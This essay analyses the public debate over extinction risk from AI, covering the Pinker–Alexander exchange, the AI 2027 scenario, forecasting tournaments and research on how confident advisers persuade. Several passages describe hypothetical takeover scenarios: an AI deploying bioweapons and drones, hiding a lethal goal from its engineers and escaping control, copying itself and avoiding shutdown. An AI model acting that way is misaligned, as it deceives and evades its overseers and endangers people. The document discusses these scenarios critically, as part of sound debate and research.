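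Comparing artificial general intelligence to a time machine is unfair, because nobody has seen a time machine, while human brains show that something with very broad abilities can exist. Rao answers that people don't have general intelligence either. That may be true, but a machine with abilities as broad as a person's would be enough for the singularitarians' argument.

Restating a claim more modestly is fair if the speaker qualified it from the start. When Modis predicted that internet use would level off near 72 per cent, he said in the same paper that the figure was notional, so the qualification was not a later retreat. *AI 2027* is a harder case. Its authors' median dates were always later than 2027, but the note explaining this came seven months after publication, and many more people must have seen the title than the note.

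### Who has to prove what?

Fisher and Severini place the burden of proof on the believers, who must defend an answer to each of the three questions and, in the strong version, be certain of all three answers. Scott Alexander places it on the sceptics, arguing that they have no right to assume AI progress will stop just short of human ability, since nobody has a compelling argument for where it will level off.

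He is right, but ignorance about the ceiling gives nobody a reason to expect a high one either. The burden of proof also depends on whether people are deciding what to believe or what to do. Someone who wants others to believe that AI will transform the world should give them reasons. A company that wants to release a potentially dangerous product should give the public evidence that it is safe, as a drug maker does, even if nobody has shown that it will hurt anyone. People often confuse these two standards. If a company can't prove that its AI is safe, regulators may have good reason to block the release, but the company's failure doesn't show that the AI will kill everybody.

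Both sides also argue by choosing comparisons that favor them, and both have taken comparisons from nuclear physics. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opened a talk against the fear of superintelligence, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), with a worry from 1945 that the first atomic bomb test might burn up the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and the atmosphere would burn if the bomb made the air hot enough to keep this reaction going. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they were right.

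Simeone quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who takes superintelligence seriously, on an example from 1933. Russell recalls that Ernest Rutherford confidently denied that anyone would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and that less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

One of these stories is about a false alarm and the other is about a false reassurance, but two chosen stories can't show how often either happens. Cegłowski's example is more useful because it includes the reason for the physicists' confidence. They understood the laws that govern nuclear reactions, and they did the calculation before they set off the bomb. Nobody has laws like that for artificial minds, which should make people less sure of both disaster and safety.

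Comparisons help most when the cases share a mechanism or practical problem. Eden compares AI with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s biologists paused some of these experiments, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed work. This shows that scientists can be cautious without abandoning a field. But those biologists faced dangers they considered immediate, and they weren't competing for hundreds of billions of dollars.

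### "Could" and "absurd"

Bostrom wrote that the outcome of building a superintelligence "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". "Could" alone would state only a possibility, but "could easily" suggests a substantial probability without committing him to a figure. In the same book he argues that refusing to give probabilities doesn't remove the uncertainty and "would just hide it from view", so by his own standard he should put a number on "could easily".

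A mere possibility is sometimes enough to justify an investigation. The physicists at Los Alamos didn't need to think a nuclear bomb would probably ignite the atmosphere before checking whether it could. But a mere possibility can't justify every precaution, so the probability still matters.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a strange idea as a false one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Cooper needn't worry about that scenario, and called such fears "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Coxon had said "might", which allows for a very small chance, and Marcus answered with a flat denial. Most AI researchers would probably agree with Marcus about 2030, but many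 of them would do so because the date is close, and they would not call the idea absurd.

Implausibility is a good reason to reject a claim that conflicts with well-tested knowledge, such as the claim that somebody has built a perpetual-motion machine, but a feeling of implausibility has been a poor guide to what computers can do. Eden recalls that in the 1970s most experts didn't expect a computer to play chess really well any time soon. Bostrom adds that people once thought a chess grandmaster's skill required general intelligence. The example should trouble believers too, because the machine that mastered chess could do nothing else, and anyone who had taken it as a sign of general intelligence would have been badly wrong.

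### Scenarios and jokes

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. Although a coherent scenario shows only that an outcome is possible, writing one is still worthwhile because gaps in an argument are easier to notice in a story, and readers can look for points at which people might have intervened.

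In November 2026, Steven Pinker used the believers' vivid scenarios against them. His essay, condensed in Chinese as 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?", 2026), opens with the Consensus-1 passage and then lists other people's scenarios. In Bostrom's scenario, mosquito-like robots emerge from every square metre of the Earth at the same moment. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's, an AI sends DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the products. In one by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a biological weapon gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer.

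These scenarios sound mad when read one after another, but different people wrote them over many years, mostly as illustrations. A critic can find every one of them far-fetched without showing that all routes together are unlikely. Pinker's readers may still fairly wonder why, with so many routes, the writers keep choosing ones that depend on technology nobody has invented.

Open ridicule is also common. Critics have called the Singularity the "rapture of the nerds", and an American think-tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden objects that such labels lead the public to think the subject isn't worth discussing. In his last paragraph, though, he asks for a reasoned debate and then says the issues are too important to leave to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines".

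Restating a joke seriously is one way to check whether it contains an argument. Floridi jokes that turkeys will outgrow the planet if their weight keeps rising, and the serious version is a sound objection to extending trends too far. Calling the singularity the "rapture of the nerds" compares believers to Christians waiting for the end of the world, which has no bearing on whether AI will improve itself.

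### Explaining the opponent

When people can't understand how anyone could hold a view, they often attribute it to the holder's personality or motives. Rao thinks the fear of superintelligence comes from clever people who overestimate how much cleverness matters, and he suspects that those who worry most also believe they are the smartest people around. The investor Marc Andreessen divided those who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". Geoffrey Hinton has explained his own view this way, saying that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament and that he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed".

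Along with his diagnosis, Rao argues that extra intelligence must bring diminishing returns, because many people with record IQ scores have led sad or unremarkable lives. But the range of human intelligence is narrow, and people remember these lives because they are surprising. A person with a very high IQ also can't make thousands of copies of himself and set them all to work. Rao's diagnosis applies equally to skeptics, since a professor may enjoy believing that no machine could do a professor's job.

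A speaker's motives matter when the speaker asks for trust, but much less when anyone can check the argument. Marcus drew roughly this line with Coxon. He thought Coxon's prediction was absurd, but defended Coxon against false rumours about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against the charge, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus accepted that Coxon could report what people inside the companies think, but doubted his expertise on some other points.

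### A challenge to a duel

Most of these moves appeared in the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026. It began on 20 September, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. Alexander offered to debate him anywhere, at any time.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He joked that he would "delope", a duelling term for firing into the ground to end a quarrel. Formal debates with an audience vote, he wrote, are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated subject to two positions and reward the best put-down, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. He had taken part in only one and thought nobody had learned much from it, although his side won. He also asked why two people who like bets should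 bet on an audience's opinion instead of on predictions that events can settle.

Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". He said he had attacked an idea, not a person, and had never called Alexander names. But Alexander had accused him of making or passing on claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are men, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. Both statements can be true, since a person can spread insults about a group without insulting any particular member.

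In the letter, Pinker objected that believers treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argued that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone, and that engineers test their machines and build in safeguards. When Michael Shermer introduced his interview with Pinker that November, he was still asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Most singularitarians don't think it does. They argue instead from instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to seek power because power would help it achieve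 that goal.

### "Really?"

Alexander replied on 6 October with a letter of about ten thousand words. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because California law doesn't allow him to challenge anyone to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable", and imagined reading Pinker's sentences to him on stage and asking "Really?" after each one.

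He began with the arguments, however, and promised to attack Pinker's honour afterwards. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He also appealed to Pinker's own field, psychology, where researchers find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and call the common factor *g*. Researchers have reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models show one too, since newer models are better than older ones at translation, sonnets and political forecasting.

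This is good evidence that "more intelligent" means something, but it doesn't show that a machine's abilities will keep rising together. Companies train each generation of models with more data and computing power on every kind of task, which would raise all the scores whether or not they depended on a single ability. The models' judgement has also lagged behind their coding. And *g* has no bearing on the second half of Pinker's argument, because a mind may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, however well it scores on tests.

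A formal definition that Eden discusses gives each of them part of what he wants. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The result is the single number Alexander would like, but it is a total of performances on separate problems, as Pinker would like, and an agent with a high total can still be hopeless at some of them. There is no general way to calculate K, so nobody can use the formula to rank GPT-6 against a person.

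### Six links

Pinker published his long answer on 23 November. He took over Alexander's question, and Pinker called its first part "Really? Really?". In the Chinese version, his main argument is that a chain of six things would have to happen before AI could exterminate humanity:

1. Somebody builds a superhuman AI that can invent weapons like the ones in the scenarios, such as self-copying machines that travel on the jet stream.
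2. It acquires the goal, or sub-goal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build and test it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes armies, health services, defensive AI systems and everyone else who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in an unpredictable world.

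For the six-link chain to have a 30 per cent chance, close to the top of Alexander's range, each link needs a probability of about 82 per cent (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30), which Pinker does not find credible.

As with any such chain, the answer depends on how its author divides it into links. The last three links overlap heavily, because an AI that had the means to kill people in submarines would already have dealt with most of the resistance. If those three are treated as one, the chain has four links, and 74 per cent for each gives the same 30 per cent. The second link may not be necessary, since one of the scenarios Pinker lists has an AI that keeps building factories until their waste heat boils the oceans, which kills everyone without anybody having intended it. Without that link, the remaining three would need only 67 per cent each to give the same result. The first link is much too specific, since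 an AI could be dangerous without jet-stream machines.

The figure of 82 per cent sounds absurd mainly because Pinker chose to have six links. That doesn't show that 30 per cent is right. Pinker's list is still a useful reminder of how much has to go wrong, and Alexander's readers can reasonably ask which links he thinks are likely and why.

Arguments also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Pinker's English text only implies that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for extinction rather than AGI, but NetEase (网易) states this outright.

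### What they actually dispute

The introduction to the Chinese version makes a point that is easy to miss in the letters. Both men think AI could do serious harm, and both want measures to make it safer. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist, awards points for each exchange and complains that the two have wasted their readers' time, because they agree that the machine is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. With allowance for the satire, these are the main disagreements:

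| Subject | Pinker | Alexander | Could evidence settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | Many mechanisms, each good at some problems | A general ability that grows with each generation of models | Partly, by tracking whether abilities keep rising together |
| AI's dependence on chips and electricity | Protects people, who supply both | Protects them little, because they will hand over control | Yes, by watching how much control they hand over |
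| Odds of extinction | "Moods with decimal points" | One in five to one in three | Hardly |
| Suffering in machines | Concern about it is "depraved" | It may be real | Not with present methods |

They also differ over what to do first. Pinker fears that talk of extinction spreads panic and fatalism and distracts people from cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI agents that get out of hand. Robbins writes that neither man wants a ban, but later says Alexander sees only two acceptable futures: either alignment research succeeds, or minds more intelligent than ours are permanently banned. Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to today's AI and the second to superintelligence. It is hard to find what either man would have a government do next year, because so much of the writing is about honour, hair and duels.

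In their letters, each man quoted the other at length and had weeks to reply. This turned Pinker's general scepticism into six separate claims that anyone can examine and made Alexander explain what he meant by intelligence, which a debate on a stage probably would not have done. But each also chose which of the other's points to emphasise, and both were writing for large audiences that were already on their side.

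### Writing it together

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree just as widely. But a year earlier, in late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027* had instead joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in stating what they agreed on. The magazine *Asterisk* published their statement.

They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (roughly, AI that can do whatever skilled people can) arrived, and that strong AGI built and released in the near future would not be normal at all. They expected AI to master most existing tests soon while still failing at some ordinary tasks, and to matter at least as much as the internet. They considered alignment unsolved and thought AI should not control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open about their work and governments to understand it better, and they said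 a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

Some of the statement is so broad that it commits nobody to much. A technology at least as important as the internet could be anything from a better internet to something that ends the world. No author gave up their forecasts, and when every author can veto every sentence, the most disputed claims drop out. A reader would therefore learn little from the statement about why Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion and Narayanan doesn't.

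But the joint statement showed that much of the disagreement was about whether strong AGI would come soon, and much less of it was about what AGI would mean if it did. Narayanan and Kapoor were not claiming that a machine able to do everything would be harmless, nor were Kokotajlo and Lifland claiming that the chatbots of 2025 were about to take over. Pinker and Alexander never isolated their disagreement so clearly. The statement also listed measures that both sides supported and that governments could adopt immediately, without waiting to see who was right, such as audits and reporting rules for AI companies.

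## Do arguments or a confident tone change minds?

The joint statement in *Asterisk* recorded what its authors already agreed on. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament instead asked people who disagreed about threats to humanity to persuade one another. They argued for four months and could win money for predicting short-range events, correctly guessing what the others would say, and persuading them.

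Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent.

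Their explanation is that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think, and do so more freely when results are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because even an unbiased person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias, though it may only reflect whom these participants usually talk to.

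The tournament was also a poor setting for persuasion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15. Many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as the usual hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how a machine could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, the man began to think the problem could be solved. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

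Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose to 1 per cent, still a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

The result did persuade one onlooker, Scott Alexander, to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25, because so many experts and good forecasters disagreed with him. He would have lowered it further if he hadn't read McCluskey's account of their arguments, which he thought were bad. The organisers had hoped that people would persuade each other with arguments, but Alexander changed his mind because of how many people disagreed with him.

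### What would change your mind?

Some readers suspected that the two sides had never really understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

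Twenty-two people took part. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky used to lead, paid for the project and recommended some of these eleven. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

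The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median answers to that question and some others:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
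| By 2100, AI surpasses people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on the main question shrank by a fifth, but little of that change was due to the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

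Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the first item on the worried side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The worried side left out the sceptics' point that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous.

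The sceptics were just as sure as their opponents that AI would surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century, but they expected people to stay in charge for about four hundred years longer than their opponents did. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still require people. The two sides agreed that very capable AI is possible and disagreed mostly about how quickly it would transform the world. Their similar answers about severe harm over the next thousand years call for more caution, because "severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being, and the two sides may have been imagining quite different futures.

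### The search for a crux

The organisers wanted to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible. They and the participants thought of about 250 and collected forecasts on the best 33.

Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 25 per cent again:

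0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

The estimate she expects to hold after the news, on average, has to equal her current one, because if she expected the news to lower it, she should lower it now. At least half the people in each group had a crux roughly as informative as this one.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and their opponents would become less worried if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, since the average of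 her possible later estimates would then be above 0.1 per cent. Two people this far apart can't both expect to meet in the middle, and one of them would have to be very surprised if they did.

The two sides also had different cruxes, or questions whose answers could change their minds. The worried participants' cruxes were mostly about how alignment research would go, while the sceptics' were about whether lethal new technologies or a power-seeking AI would appear. Some of the most debated topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy and many of its abilities, were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the strongest for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

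The sceptics started their forecasts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute summary disagreed about what this meant. One pointed out that it is a real difference in outlook only if the worried participants trust such arguments on other subjects too, and that otherwise it may be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, which takes more steps. A third thought that an argument is probably not a good one if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

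The third reader's rule is sensible in general but less so here. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress by even more than the experts did, so their resistance deserves less weight on this subject than it would on elections.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly can't represent everyone who holds these views. No comparison group spent the same eight weeks reading the news without arguing, so nobody can say exactly what the arguments contributed. The participants' probability estimates may also differ more than their views on what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

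### The pull of a confident adviser

Hardly anyone will spend 80 hours arguing about AI, and most people hear only a few minutes from someone who sounds more or less sure. Psychologists have studied how listeners respond to a speaker's confidence. The studies below concern topics like share prices, job skills and sports results rather than AI, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who gave the chance that each of several shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They believed he knew more, and in the third experiment they also believed he had been right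 more often. Price and Stone call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

An invented example shows how this rule misleads. Two advisers recommend the same ten shares, and seven rise. The first had given each share a 70 per cent chance of rising and the second 95 per cent, so a listener who follows the rule hires the second. But the first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.27, and lower is better. Someone who claimed to know nothing and gave every share a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, which is better than the second adviser.

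It is unclear who is most swayed by a confident tone. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard liked the extreme adviser more. Yet *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation seems to justify certainty. Both findings can be right, because enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits. The same research found that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even when it is lower on average. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may therefore trust the pair's near-certainty about the outcome more because they admit doubt about the date.

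### When the adviser turns out to be wrong

Overconfident people sometimes lose credibility later. In earlier experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and others, eyewitnesses who had been confident and wrong about one memory became less believable about other memories. But in other researchers' group studies, overconfident people kept their status even after everyone had seen how badly they did.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, attributed the difference to how people expressed their confidence. In five experiments, they asked participants to compare a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers. Some of the confident people stated how sure they were, while others showed it only through posture and tone of voice. Participants at first preferred the confident person in both cases. After learning how that person had actually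 performed, they preferred the cautious person to those who had stated their overconfidence, but still preferred those who had only acted confident to the cautious person.

A confident manner hurt the speaker only when it clearly referred to a specific claim that could turn out false. Tenney and colleagues conclude that a confident manner is usually safe because it leaves room for denial, since listeners can't tell whether a loud voice meant the speaker was 60 or 95 per cent sure.

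In the experiments, participants could learn within the session how well the people being compared had performed. In the AI debate, that may take decades, which gives supporters time to forget or reinterpret what someone said.

### Sounding sure about an uncertain answer

A speaker can confidently give an uncertain forecast, such as "I've studied this closely, and the chance is between 10 and 30 per cent." Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the speaker's confidence from the forecast's uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another.

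When choosing between two advisers, most participants leaned towards the one whose advice included some uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception in the ratings was the word "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added a confidence interval to a numerical estimate. In all but one, participants were at least somewhat more likely to follow the estimate with the interval.

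These results are not easy to reconcile with Price and Stone's study, in which both advisers gave probabilities and students still preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Perhaps people accept a probability as good advice when they judge it alone, but take a more extreme one as a sign of greater knowledge when they compare two advisers. If so, an AI researcher who says 10 per cent will do well in an interview but badly in a debate against somebody who says 99 per cent.

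Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw facts on subjects such as unemployment or migration along with how uncertain those facts were. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of a numerical range. An official statistician's range comes from data and a known method, whereas a range around a p(doom) is one person's guess at how far off their own guess might be. That range may still win trust because, as Valentine warned, listeners tend to assume that a method lies behind it.

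### What AI warnings do to the public

Critics such as O'Sullivan say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (3,000, 3,000 and 4,800). Most were American, and 1,500 were British. The experiments randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

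The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. A version with a ten-point scale gave a weaker result.

The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

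This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence against the form O'Sullivan cares about most, which concerns governments. Ministers have limited time and legislatures can pass only so many bills, so concern about extinction could take government attention away from warehouse workers without changing what any voter thinks. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions in the same session in which people read the headlines. Their comparison group read nothing, so part of any effect may come from reading about AI in general.

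Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for their messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Drawing partly on message tests, they report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think such nearer harms are more likely. But an engaging message is not necessarily accurate, and somebody who believes extinction is the main danger would be talking about something else to get people's attention.

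A study of a live audience had a different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin for 35 and took questions. The audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

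| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most and also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. An hour with a persuasive speaker could equally have produced it, whether or not he was right. The 20 per cent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, there was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Still, the pattern is consistent with the tournament, in which people who already had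 a view hardly changed it.

Public estimates can also shift without any argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public as part of its tournament project, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. People whose estimates depend that much on the format probably have no firm estimate, which may be why an hour with Soares can move a newcomer by 12 points.

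### What this rewards

If the findings about advisers carry over to AI, a campaigner gains by sounding sure and loses only if the claim can be shown to be wrong. Nobody can disprove "Superintelligence would kill everyone" until someone builds one, but "AGI in 2027" can be checked when that year ends. Forecasters who give dates and probabilities, as the *AI 2027* team does, therefore risk their reputations more than people who make larger claims with no deadline, even though the forecasters' claims are the ones others can check.

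Sceptics also have an incentive to sound certain without making a claim that could be proved wrong. They can convey near-certainty with a joke, a weary tone or the word "preposterous", without giving a probability. If AI keeps improving, they can say they never ruled that out. Gary Marcus took a bigger risk with his "pure fantasy" remark about AI and mathematics, because events could prove it wrong.

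A bold mistake may also make other people less believable. One confident mistake made the eyewitnesses less believable about their other memories. If listeners treat "the AI doomers" or "the AI sceptics" as a single witness, one person can get attention for a rash prediction, and everyone on that side will be harder to believe if it fails. No one has tested whether listeners group people this way.

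Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that an advocate can state an honest range in a firm voice and lose nothing. But Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines, and Kestin and Soares varied nothing, so neither study shows whether "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" persuades people more or less than "extinction is nearly certain", or whether a sceptic who calls extinction "unlikely" reassures them as well as one who calls it "absurd".

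Researchers could test whether a confident tone changes minds by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning from the same speaker and varying only the stated probability. Other groups would hear a sceptic's reassurance, varied in the same way. Some weeks later, the researchers would need to tell participants that one of the speaker's short-range forecasts had failed, then ask again whom they trust and what they want governments to do. Some groups should hear both speakers, because most people encounter both views. In experiments on science communication, giving error ranges has seldom reduced scientists' credibility, but open disagreement among experts sometimes has. Hearing two confident speakers contradict each other might therefore only convince people that nobody knows.
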